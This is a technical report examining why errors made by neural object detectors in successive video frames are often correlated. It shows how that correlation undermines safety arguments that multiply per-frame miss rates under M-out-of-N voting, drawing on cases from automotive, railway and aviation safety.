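# Correlated perception errors across video frames and the limits of multi-frame voting

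## The argument that many frames make a miss unlikely

An object detector is a program that lists the objects in an image. Each entry usually holds a class label such as "pedestrian", a rectangle around the object (the bounding box) and a confidence score. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples. In cars, trains and aircraft, a detector processes images many times a second, and other software uses the results to decide whether something is in the way. Multi-frame voting bases that decision on several images instead of one. How much this improves safety depends on whether errors in successive images occur independently or together.

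### Hits, misses and false alarms

A frame is one sensor image, or one sweep of a lidar (a laser scanner) or radar, together with the detector's output for it. When an object is present, the frame is a hit if the detector reports the object and a miss, or false negative, if it does not. A report of an object where there is none is a false alarm, or false positive.

Evaluators use a matching rule to decide whether a reported box counts as a hit. They divide the area where it overlaps an annotator's box by the total area the two boxes cover, and accept the match if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more boxes that lie well off the object, but it also counts more usable detections as errors. The per-frame miss rate, p, is the share of frames containing an object where the detector misses that object. Researchers more often publish recall, which is 1 − p.

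False alarms are harder to express as a rate, because nobody can count the places in an image where a detector correctly reports nothing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, therefore counts them per image. It allows a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, and false alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. Lowering the confidence threshold makes the first limit easier to meet and the second harder, because it yields fewer misses but more false alarms.

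### Rules for deciding from several frames

At 10 frames a second, a detector with p = 0.01 misses a continuously visible object about 360 times an hour. A car that treated the object as gone after each miss would be undriveable. The detector's output therefore normally goes to a tracker, which links detections over time and keeps estimating an object's position through the frames in which the detector misses it.

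The simplest rule drops an object once the detector has missed it k times in a row. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through a safety case in which the tracker drops a car after nine consecutive misses, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the same number. An M-out-of-N rule confirms an object when the detector finds it in at least M of N frames, consecutive or not. A majority vote is the case where M is just over half of N.

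If each frame is a miss with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an M-out-of-N rule fails to confirm a real object is the binomial sum

P(fail) = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from N − M + 1 to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of N. For a few common rules the formula gives:

| The object is lost when there are | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
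| 1 miss in 1 frame | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 or more misses in 3 frames | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| 5 misses in 5 frames | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 or more misses in 12 frames | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

Bayesian accumulation updates the probability that the object is there after each frame. Let f be the chance of a false alarm at that spot in a frame with no object. A hit multiplies the odds that the object is there by (1 − p)/f, and a miss multiplies them by p/(1 − f). With p and f both at 0.01, each hit raises the odds 99-fold and each miss lowers them 99-fold, so five misses in a row cut them by a factor of about 9.5 billion. This multiplication is valid only if the frames are independent given whether the object is there. Tracking filters require a similar condition. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report of the European aviation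 regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, lists uncorrelated errors among the assumptions that filtering techniques require.

### Scores per frame, targets per hour

Detectors are scored on test sets of labelled images, so their scores are naturally expressed per image. Safety engineers use hourly rates because people are exposed to danger over time. They can add the rates for brakes, sensors and software, then compare the total with a human driver's rate or with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency of dangerous failure that a safety target allows. In civil aviation, even a "minor" failure condition may occur no more than once in 1,000 flight hours.

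The accuracy of learned detectors falls far short of safety targets for driving. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses human driving as its benchmark and sets a target of one severe accident in 100,000 hours. It compares this with an accuracy of 80% to 99% per object for a good learned detector. The gap is partly offset because an accident requires a hazard on the road as well as a failure in the car. But this effect may be small. For highway driving, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that 19.9% of severe perception errors can turn into vehicle failures, a reduction of only a factor of five.

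Railways also have to convert per-image error probabilities into hourly hazard rates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, states that the probability of misclassifying an image cannot currently be reduced below 0.02. It calculates an hourly hazard rate by combining such probabilities with the assumption that obstacles or degraded data occur twice a day. When a camera system has a high frame rate, voting over frames looks like the obvious way to close the remaining gap to an acceptable hazard rate.

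### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: The miss rate p measured on a test set also holds in use.

Premise 2: Harm requires k misses in a row.

Premise 3: Misses in different frames are independent, so the chance of k misses in k given frames is pᵏ.

Premise 4: Multiplying that chance by the number of frames in an hour gives the hourly failure rate.

Conclusion: A detector with a modest score per frame can meet a demanding target per hour.

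With p = 0.01, k = 5, 10 frames a second and an object that is always in view, the chance that five given frames are all misses is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. An hour has 36,000 frames, and a run of misses can start at any of them if the frame before was a hit, which has probability 0.99. The expected number of runs is therefore 36,000 × 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. That is one run in about 280,000 hours, or 32 years of non-stop operation, which would beat the human-driver target of Popov and colleagues by a factor of nearly three.

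The low rate comes almost entirely from the exponent. Waiting for a sixth frame takes a tenth of a second and lowers the rate another hundredfold. But if the true miss rate is 0.02 instead of 0.01, runs of five become about 32 times as frequent, so a small failure of premise 1 has a large effect. The rest of this report is mainly about premise 3, because it justifies the exponent, but the other three premises need testing too.

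### The argument in published work

Si, Krini and colleagues make the simplest version of the argument in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (2022). They start from a pedestrian detector with an average precision of 90.2%, require two hits in three frames, and calculate that the figure rises to 97.3% if the frames are independent. The binomial arithmetic is right, but average precision summarises how precision changes as recall rises, not the probability of a hit in a given frame. They also assume independence without giving evidence for it.

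Salay and colleagues make the argument much more carefully, for a car that has stopped ahead and a lidar detector running at 10 frames a second. They tested the detector on 1,479 frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, using uncrowded scenes with a car ahead. It missed the car in 5.2% of the frames, and they raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. In their analysis, a crash requires at least 14 misses: nine before the tracker drops the car, and five more for the interruption in braking to become dangerous. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. At a miss rate of 6.7%, the binomial probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵.

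The paper cautiously does not require the 14 misses to be consecutive. If it had required an unbroken run, as premise 2 does, the same assumption of independence would have produced a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per approach. Such a figure is hard to believe for any machine, let alone one that misses a car in one frame out of twenty. The paper calls the independence assumption appropriate only for "typical" cars. With an unusual car, one miss probably means that all later frames will be misses too.

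An aviation example applies the argument in reverse, starting from a safety target and deriving how accurate the detector must be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The example comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It has 12 images and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. Solving the binomial formula for p shows that the detector can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the target. Pai sets the maximum miss rate at 10%, where the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

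Pai concedes that premise 3 is false here, because successive images of a runway scene are correlated and a network without memory turns correlated inputs into correlated outputs. Pai's defence is that the binomial model only sets the requirements, which developers must then verify on real, correlated data. That is reasonable, but a detector can meet the 10% limit on per-image misses and still fail at confirmation far too often. Suppose it misses the same one sign in ten in every image and always detects the other nine. Its per-image miss rate is 10%, but it would fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted share. This failure would show up in a test of the whole confirmation step but not in a test of the per-image rate.

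A requirement can also apply to sequences directly, which avoids multiplying per-image miss rates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. For a single pedestrian, independent misses at a rate of 7% would break that rule in about 4% of sequences, and the rate would have to be near 3% to satisfy it. If misses are not independent, counting failed sequences will still capture the effect, whatever its cause.

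### Why it appeals, and where it is sound

Voting over frames is attractive partly because it needs only a short wait, not a second sensor or a better network. The arithmetic comes from redundant hardware, where engineers have long multiplied the failure probabilities of separate components. The freight-train study does this for three obstacle detection modules, in a system that brakes the train as soon as they disagree. It assumes that the modules fail independently because each has different training and different image recognition software. Five successive frames from one camera pass through the same lens and the same network, so there is no comparable reason to assume that their errors are independent.

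For some faults the argument is still correct. A random electronic fault that corrupts one image in transmission and then vanishes does not affect the next image. Sensor noise, the small random variation in pixel values, also arises separately in each exposure. If noise alone determines whether a faint object clears the detection threshold, successive frames are independent trials, and pᵏ is the right formula as long as the object stays equally faint. Cima and colleagues describe a related case inside the network, an isolated glitch at one particular input that changing a single pixel might correct.

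All these cases depend on something relevant changing between one frame and the next. A typical trained network always produces the same output for the same image, so a hundred identical frames give no more information than one. For the task of locating an oncoming car, Salay and colleagues treat errors due to rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, whereas errors due to the way the car's surface reflects light recur in every frame because the surface stays the same.

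## What independence between frames means and why errors persist

Two frames are independent if knowing whether the detector missed in one does not change the probability that it missed in the other. If the probability of a miss in each frame is p, the probability of a miss in both is then p × p. Persistence, a, is the probability of a miss in the next frame given a miss in this one. Independence requires a = p, which means that a detector that has just missed a pedestrian is as likely as usual to miss the same pedestrian in the next frame.

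### Two frames, four outcomes

Take two detectors that each miss an object in 10% of frames. For two successive frames, the joint probabilities might be:

| Result in two successive frames | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| miss, then miss | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| miss, then hit | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| hit, then miss | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| hit, then hit | 0.81 | 0.85 |

A test that only counts misses per frame cannot tell these detectors apart. Yet persistence is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. Correlation puts the difference on a fixed scale:

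ρ = (P(miss in both) − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (a − p) / (1 − p)

The numerator of the first fraction is the covariance. The value of ρ is 0 for the independent detector, 0.44 for the correlated one, and 1 for a detector whose second result always repeats the first. It is negative if a miss makes a hit more likely in the next frame.

Positive correlation can hurt or help, depending on the task. In the table it lowers the chance of at least one hit from 0.99 to 0.95 but raises the chance of two hits from 0.81 to 0.85. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the second effect, because its method has to get both an object's class and its position right. Occlusion, distance and poor image quality make both tasks harder together, so the paper assumes only that the correlation is not negative, instead of assuming independence. Multiplying the two success rates then gives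 a lower limit on the chance of getting both right. For a brake that needs one hit in five frames, positive correlation means that multiplying the miss rates underestimates the chance of missing in all five.

Zero correlation is the same as independence for two hit-or-miss results, but for three or more, zero correlation between every pair does not guarantee that all the results are independent together. Suppose the first two frames are coin flips and the third is a miss only when exactly one of them is a miss. Any two of the three frames are independent, but three misses in a row cannot occur. The formula pᵏ requires the product rule to hold for all k frames together.

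### Scenes of unequal difficulty

The correlated column can arise even if no frame influences the next. Suppose the detector never misses the object in four scenes out of five, but in the fifth it has a 50% chance of missing it in each frame, independently of the other frames. The average miss rate is 10%, so if frames were independent across all scenes, the chance of two misses would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The actual chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times higher, because misses happen only in the difficult scenes, where the chance of another miss is 50%.

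Statisticians call this conditional independence: the frames are independent given the scene, but not overall. If q is the miss rate in a particular scene and p is its average, then

P(miss in both) = average of q² = p² + variance of q.

The covariance between two frames is therefore the variance of difficulty between scenes, and it vanishes only if all scenes are equally difficult.

Reliability researchers found the same result when studying whether programs written separately for the same job fail independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* traces the key idea to a 1985 publication by Eckhardt and Lee. The demands on a program vary in difficulty, so the failures of different versions cannot be independent, and a system built from several versions is on average less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. This shortfall grows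 as difficulty varies more. The algebra is the same with frames in place of programs and scenes in place of demands.

Whether frames can be treated as independent therefore depends largely on what is taken as given. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2012) studied a robot that searches buildings for doors and signs. Many such systems treat views as independent given the robot's position and whether the object is present. Velez and colleagues argue that the whole environment must be given as well. If the robot stands still in front of a static scene, they expect images after the first handful to add nothing new. The Bayesian updating described earlier would still count every additional image as new evidence.

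Modelling the whole environment is impractical, so one study approximates it. Its simplest model treats a new view from the same spot as a repeat of the old one. The weight given to a new view grows in proportion to its distance from the nearest earlier view, and the model treats the view as fully independent at 3 metres, a threshold chosen by experiment.

Pedestrian tracking has a similar difficulty. In *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) took the standard model from radar tracking, in which an object's detection probability depends only on its own state. They fitted it to MOT-17, a public set of pedestrian videos, using a common neural detector, and estimated a constant detection probability of 0.529. But the probability changed with how much of a pedestrian was visible, which depends on where other people are standing, a factor the model leaves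 out. A person half hidden in one frame is usually half hidden in the next, so this omission is also a source of correlation over time. The resulting tracker did not significantly improve on a simpler one with an M-out-of-N rule, although Krejčí and colleagues found several other mismatches that may have contributed.

Dependence can also come solely from the assessor's incomplete knowledge. Pedroni and Zio's *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes dependence between events from dependence between estimates of their probabilities. Suppose misses are independent, but an engineer cannot tell whether the miss probability p is 0.01 or 0.19 and thinks both equally likely. The engineer's best estimate of p is 0.1, but the engineer should put the chance of two misses at 0.018, not 0.01. More testing would remove this excess, but not the excess due to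 difficult scenes, because the scenes would still differ.

### Three shapes of dependence

In the simplest case, a miss makes the next miss more likely, but the effect soon fades. This can happen when a lamp post passes between the camera and a pedestrian, or when a bump causes motion blur. If the chance of a miss depends only on the previous result, the correlation between frames n steps apart is ρⁿ. With p = 0.1 and a = 0.5, it falls from 0.44 for neighbouring frames to less than 0.02 for frames five steps apart. At 10 frames a second, results a full second apart are almost independent.

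Waiting longer between frames reduces error correlation much less when the errors come from differences between objects. A hard object is one that the detector misses in most or all frames because of what it is or how it appears. For example, Velez and colleagues note that a door detector may respond differently to reflective glass doors and solid oak ones. Their 3-metre model treats all doors alike, so it cannot represent this difference and would count misses from two distant viewpoints as separate evidence. They therefore also built a model that uses earlier views of the same door to predict correlated results. In the five-scene example, the correlation is 0.44 both between neighbouring frames and between frames a hundred steps apart, provided the scene stays equally difficult.

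Both mechanisms can produce the same two-frame table. An evaluator can distinguish them only by comparing frames further apart or by following individual objects through a whole sequence.

A common cause is a single condition that produces many errors at once, across objects as well as frames. Cima and colleagues mention the example of a camera blinded by the sun. Suppose such glare is present 1% of the time and raises the miss rate from 0.01 to 0.9 for everything in view. The average miss rate is only 0.019, but the detector misses both of two pedestrians in a given frame with probability 0.0082, about 23 times the product of their separate miss rates. A study that follows one pedestrian at a time would not reveal this correlation between pedestrians. A gap in the training data can be a common cause on a much larger scale, because it affects every vehicle that runs the same network.

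### Flicker and persistence

Flicker, a change in a detector's output between nearly identical frames, might seem to be evidence against persistent errors. *Albireo* (2026), a system for running video detectors on low-power devices, uses the term "detector flicker" for cases where an object detected confidently in one frame drops below the confidence threshold in the next, although it is still visible. Partial occlusion and changes in lighting, blur or scale can all cause this. The system keeps the object in the output through at most two consecutive misses. In pilot runs, extending this limit to five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen.

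Flicker can be substantial. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) examines three methods that assign a class to every pixel of drone footage. Between successive sampled frames, 16% to 29% of pixels changed class, partly because the drone was moving. To correct for this movement in one method, the study used depth and camera position to match each point with itself in the next frame, but average flicker over five scenes fell only from 30.25% to 26.24%. A changed label is not necessarily an error, and these figures are for pixels, not whole objects, but they show how unstable an output can be when the scene has hardly changed.

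None of this establishes independence. In the difficult scene described above, hits and misses alternate at random, which looks like flicker on screen, but persistence over all scenes is still 0.5, five times the miss rate.

One detector can easily produce both flickering and persistent misses, because its output depends on where an object's confidence score lies relative to the threshold. A tiny change in the image makes an object flicker if its score is close to the threshold, but the detector keeps missing an object whose score is far below it. Lowering the threshold turns some persistent misses into flickering detections and some flickering detections into steady ones.

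*Following the Flow* (2026) measures the two patterns separately for small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. For each target, it reports the average length of unbroken detection and the longest run of misses, both as a share of the time the target was present. The comparison detectors often had short stretches with many hits, separated by periods with few. Their output was therefore intermittent over short spans and persistent over longer ones, a difference that a single miss rate does not capture.

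### Why neighbouring frames share their errors

Ordinary software, like a trained network, normally gives the same output for the same input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it until someone removes the fault. Failure is still a matter of probability because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. In their example, a nuclear reactor's protection system, a whole sequence of sensor readings counts as a single demand. Successive demands may be months apart, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent, but the readings within one demand are not separated in this way.

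For a camera, the sampling unit is an encounter, which is one occasion on which the system must detect a given object, from when the object first becomes visible to the last moment the system can react. Twelve images of a pedestrian from one encounter therefore count as one sample, while encounters with different pedestrians on different days may well be independent.

Consecutive images usually differ, but often in ways that are irrelevant to the error. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera recording 10 frames a second moves 1.4 metres between frames. A pedestrian 50 metres ahead appears about 3% larger in the second frame and only about 13% larger in the fifth. In those 0.4 seconds, someone bending down to tie a shoe is still bent over, their dark coat is still in front of a dark hedge, the street lamp is still dim, and a parked van still hides the same leg. If one of these conditions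 caused the detector to miss the pedestrian in the first frame, it is probably still present in the next four.

A faster camera makes neighbouring frames even more alike. At 30 frames a second, the pedestrian grows by less than 1% from one frame to the next. The formula pᵏ treats each extra frame as another independent trial, although the extra frames cover the same 0.4 seconds of the same scene.

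Cima and colleagues suggest treating successive, highly correlated images as repeated measurements to estimate how uncertain an output is. This can reveal noise, including camera noise, but it is a poor check for persistent errors, because when a detector makes the same mistake in every frame, its outputs don't vary.

### The EASA and Daedalean analysis of error covariance

Section 5.3.2 of CoDANN II, a report by Cima and colleagues, describes the conditions a network's errors must meet before a tracking filter can use its output. It treats the network as a sensor with some error on each frame. The covariance of each error must be known, and each error must be uncorrelated with errors on other frames, random changes in the object's motion, and the filter's starting estimate. The errors need not be completely independent or normally distributed. The Kalman filter, the standard method for combining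 noisy measurements over time, is optimal if errors are normally distributed and remains the best linear method if they are not, provided they are uncorrelated. Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), who work on navigation systems, note that real conditions often depart from the independent noise for which the Kalman filter is optimal, and they propose a learned filter for such cases.

When a network makes a large error on one frame, the chance of another on the next frame depends on the cause. If the image happened to fall on an isolated discontinuity of the learned function, the next image will be close by but different, so a large error there is no more likely than usual. But if the network is working in a region where training data was scarce or the task is intrinsically harder, another large error is more likely than average.

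Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space, and a video as a path through that space. A discontinuity is a tiny spot that the path touches for one frame, while a region of scarce data is larger and may take many frames to cross. If the camera and scene are both still, however, the path barely leaves its starting point and can stay inside even a small defect for a long time.

Cima and colleagues connect the isolated discontinuity with aleatory uncertainty and the difficult region with epistemic uncertainty. They take these terms from *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), which calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The epistemic label fits a region that is difficult because training data is scarce, since engineers can collect more. The rest of the mapping is less convincing.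 An intrinsically hard region may stay hard even with more data. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image. By the 2009 definition, that uncertainty is largely aleatory for a given camera, yet the helicopter will probably be just as small in the next frame. A discontinuity is a flaw in the learned function that further training might remove, which would make it epistemic.

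The preceding section of the report instead classifies systematic errors as epistemic if better training data can correct them, and as aleatory if they remain in some part of the input space and need a separate remedy. This classification seems better, and it means that aleatory errors can persist too. Whether engineers can reduce an error does not determine whether it will recur in the next frame, so calling an error aleatory does not justify multiplying miss rates.

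The practical advice in section 5.3.2 does not depend on the labels. Developers should reduce epistemic uncertainty as far as possible, because it produces sequences of large errors. They should also measure average errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions, since a good overall average can hide a weak region. Separate measurement can only reveal weak regions that somebody has thought to test. The published version omits the analysis of Daedalean's tracking component as confidential, so there is no public account of how the tracker handles correlated errors.

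A tracking filter can be tuned to a detector's errors without accounting for their correlation across frames. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) sets its filter's noise level from the variance of the detector's errors in position, heading and size. The calculation uses only detections within 2 metres of a real object, so it excludes misses, and it does not consider the order in which errors occur. If a detector placed every car half a metre to the left or right, with the side random in each frame, averaging 25 frames would reduce the typical error to 10 centimetres. If the side were instead random for each car but the same in every frame, the variance over the whole dataset would be unchanged, but the average would still be half a metre off.

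### A still pedestrian, a strange truck and a patch of glare

When a car has stopped in front of a pedestrian who is standing still, successive images differ only by sensor noise. In this example, the detector reports an object when its score reaches 0.5, and noise moves the score around its average with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the pedestrian's average score is exactly 0.5, the detector finds the pedestrian in half the frames, and the frames are independent trials. If the average is 0.4, noise must raise the score by five standard deviations to produce a detection. If the noise is normally distributed, that happens about once in 3.5 million frames, or once every 97 hours or so at 10 frames a second. The frames are still independent given the scene, and in that sense the noise argument is correct. But the formula pᵏ must then use the miss rate for this particular scene, which is practically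 1, rather than the average from a test set. Only a movement by the car or the pedestrian, or a change in the light, is likely to help.

An approaching truck of unfamiliar shape is the opposite case, because its image changes constantly. Between 100 metres and 20 metres, the image grows fivefold in width and height, and almost every pixel changes. The shape remains unfamiliar, so the whole approach may lie within one region of scarce training data. Salay and colleagues had such vehicles in mind when they limited their independence assumption to typical cars. The detector may still find the truck in some frames. Its wheels or headlights may become recognisable as it comes closer, so a realistic model would let the miss rate depend on distance as well as on the truck. Voting will help if the detector finds the truck in half of the later frames, but if it finds the truck in only one frame out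 of fifty, a majority vote will make a miss even more likely.

A passing patch of glare is harder to classify. Suppose it covers a pedestrian for one second, or ten frames. For that pedestrian alone, the errors show a short memory, because the run of misses ends by itself and the detector then works as well as before. If a cyclist is standing in the same patch, the misses for both people begin and end at about the same time, so the glare is also a common cause. The same low sun may also blind the camera of the car behind. A five-frame vote can fall entirely within the period of glare, while a thirty-frame vote would include at least twenty frames from outside it, if the car can wait three seconds.

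## How much voting gains when errors are correlated

The chance of k misses in a row is a product of k factors. The first factor is p, the chance of a miss in the first frame. Each later factor is the chance of another miss, given that every earlier frame was a miss. If misses are independent, every factor equals p, but correlation changes the later ones. The table shows the later factors for four detectors with p = 0.01.

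| Pattern of errors | After 1 miss | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Short memory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Graded difficulty | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Permanently hard objects | 0.50 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 × 10⁻³ |

With graded difficulty, the miss rate varies smoothly from object to object, and the results in any two frames of the same object have a correlation of 0.1. With permanently hard objects, the detector misses 0.5% of objects in every frame and misses the others in about 0.5% of frames. Correlation makes five misses in a row between 170,000 and 66 million times as likely as they would be if errors were independent.

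### Errors with a short memory

If the chance of a miss depends only on the previous result, hits and misses form a two-state Markov chain. The chance of k misses in k given frames is then

P = p × aᵏ⁻¹,

which for a = 0.9 is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or 0.0066. At this persistence, runs of misses last ten frames on average, or one second at 10 frames a second. They start rarely, because the overall miss rate must still come to 1%: after a hit, the chance of a miss is only about 1 in 990.

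*Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (2022) gives formulas for the waiting time until such a chain's first run of a given length. For this detector, the average wait for five misses in a row is about 1,500 frames with an object in view, compared with about ten billion if errors were independent.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the chain with just two numbers, the long-run probability of detection and the average length of a gap. In its simulations of a car following another vehicle, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection probability if the gaps were short enough.

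### Objects of unequal difficulty

Suppose instead that each object has its own miss rate q, which stays fixed throughout the encounter, and that misses of a given object are independent across frames. The chance of missing an object in all k frames is then the average of qᵏ over all objects.

This average depends heavily on the most difficult objects. For k = 5, an object with a miss rate of 1% contributes 10⁻¹⁰, while one with a miss rate of 50% contributes 0.03, about 300 million times as much.

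The beta distribution is a convenient assumption about how q varies. It has two parameters, α and β. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), which deals with votes among a language model's answers, derives them from the average p and the correlation c between any two votes:

α = p(1 − c)/c and β = (1 − p)(1 − c)/c.

The number of misses in n frames then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

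P(j misses) = C(n, j) × B(j + α, n − j + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard function related to factorials. If all k frames are misses, the formula simplifies to

P = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.1, α is 0.09 and β is 8.91, so the probability of five misses in five frames is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The probability of another miss rises after each miss because the object is more likely to be a difficult one.

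For an M-out-of-N rule, the chance of failure is the sum of P(j misses) from j = N − M + 1 to N, as in the binomial case. Pai's runway system must find a no-entry sign in at least 6 of 12 images. With a miss rate of 10%, the binomial formula gives a 0.005% chance of failure. A correlation of only 0.1 between images of the same sign raises that to 0.8%, which is 40 times the permitted 0.02%.

If a share h of objects is permanently hard and the detector misses the rest with probability q, the formula is

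P = h + (1 − h) × qᵏ.

The second term soon vanishes, but h remains. With h = 0.005, the result never falls below 0.005, however large k is.

Bayesian accumulation has the same limit. With p and f both at 0.01, five misses seemed to lower the odds that an object was there by a factor of about 9.5 billion. If 0.5% of objects are permanently hard, two misses lower the odds by a factor of about 195, and more misses do not lower them further, because a hard object produces the same detector output as an empty road.

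### What additional frames achieve

| Pattern of errors | 5 misses in a row | 20 misses in a row | 50 misses in a row | Frames needed to get below 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 |
| Short memory, a = 0.9 | 0.0066 | 0.0014 | 0.00006 | 111 |
| Graded difficulty, c = 0.1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 12 |
| 0.5% permanently hard | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | no number is enough |

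With a short memory, waiting longer works, but slowly. Each extra frame lowers the chance of an unbroken run of misses by 10%, so a tenfold reduction takes about 22 frames. Getting below 10⁻⁷ takes 111 frames, or 11 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 150 metres. For permanently hard objects, no waiting time is long enough. Two detectors can therefore have almost the same chance of five misses, 0.0066 with a short memory and 0.005 with permanently hard objects, although waiting longer would help only the first.

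Graded difficulty looks much less harmful in the table, partly because the chosen correlation is mild. With c = 0.9, the beta-binomial chance that all five frames miss is 0.008, close to the figure for short memory. But using ten times as many frames would lower the chance that every frame misses by only about 22%, and getting it below 10⁻⁷ would take around 10⁴⁵ frames.

Even the mild case assumes that miss rates follow a beta distribution, which is hard to check. With p = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this distribution implies that only about one object in 22,000 has a miss rate above one half. Those rare objects determine the results for long runs, and an evaluator who fits the distribution to an average and a correlation has probably never seen one.

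Real detectors are likely to show several of these patterns at once. Suppose one object in a million is permanently hard, and errors on all the others have a short memory with a = 0.9. The chance of an unbroken run of errors then falls steadily for nearly 90 frames before levelling off at one in a million. An engineer could not tell from the early part of the curve that it would flatten.

One way to handle such mixtures is to calculate each condition separately, as Salay and colleagues do in their safety case. For each condition, such as precipitation or a reflective car, they bound the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of errors in single frames.

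### The effective number of frames

A common way to summarise correlation is to ask how many independent frames would estimate the miss rate as precisely as the correlated ones do. If every pair of frames has correlation r, the share of misses in n frames has variance

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For independent frames, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of frames:

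n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Hidden Clones* (2026) traces the formula to Kish in 1965. It has recently become popular in research on language models, where repeated answers from one model tend to contain the same mistakes. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), for example, eight attempts at a mathematics problem count as only 2.6 independent votes when their correlation is 0.3.

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the equivalent point about the variance, which approaches p(1 − p)r rather than zero. In the earlier example where one scene in five was difficult, the correlation was 0.44 however far apart the frames were. An endless film of one scene would therefore give an evaluator no more information about the average miss rate than 2.25 independent frames.

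If correlation fades with time, so that frames m steps apart have correlation rᵐ, the effective number keeps growing. In a long window it is approximately

n_eff ≈ n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

A hundred frames recorded over ten seconds, with a correlation of r = 0.9 between neighbouring frames, are equivalent to about 5.3 independent frames. A camera that runs twice as fast records 200 frames in the same ten seconds, but neighbouring frames are closer together in time, so their correlation rises to √0.9, or about 0.949. The effective number is again about 5.3. (The exact sum, which allows for the ends of the window, gives 5.8 in both cases.) Recording for twice as long at the original speed would roughly double the effective number.

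Runs of misses show the same effect. At 10 frames a second, half a second contains five frames, and with p = 0.01 and a = 0.9 the chance that all five are misses is 0.0066. At 20 frames a second, half a second contains ten frames, and the chance that all ten are misses is 0.0062. If misses were independent, doubling the frame rate would reduce the chance from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰.

*Hidden Clones* deals with ensembles in which some vision-language models come from the same family. A large family of near-identical models adds about one effective vote but receives one vote per member, so the method first takes a vote within each family and then counts one vote per family. The gain disappears when all families are the same size, so giving each second of video one vote would not help at a constant frame rate, where every second contains the same number of frames.

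Putting the effective number into the old formula as the exponent of p underestimates the chance that every frame misses the object. Five frames with r = 0.1 have an effective number of 3.57, and with p = 0.01 the formula gives 7 × 10⁻⁸. The beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, over 200 times as high. If the correlation comes instead from permanently hard objects, about one object in a thousand is enough to produce r = 0.1, and the chance of five misses is about 0.001, or 14,000 times the formula's result.

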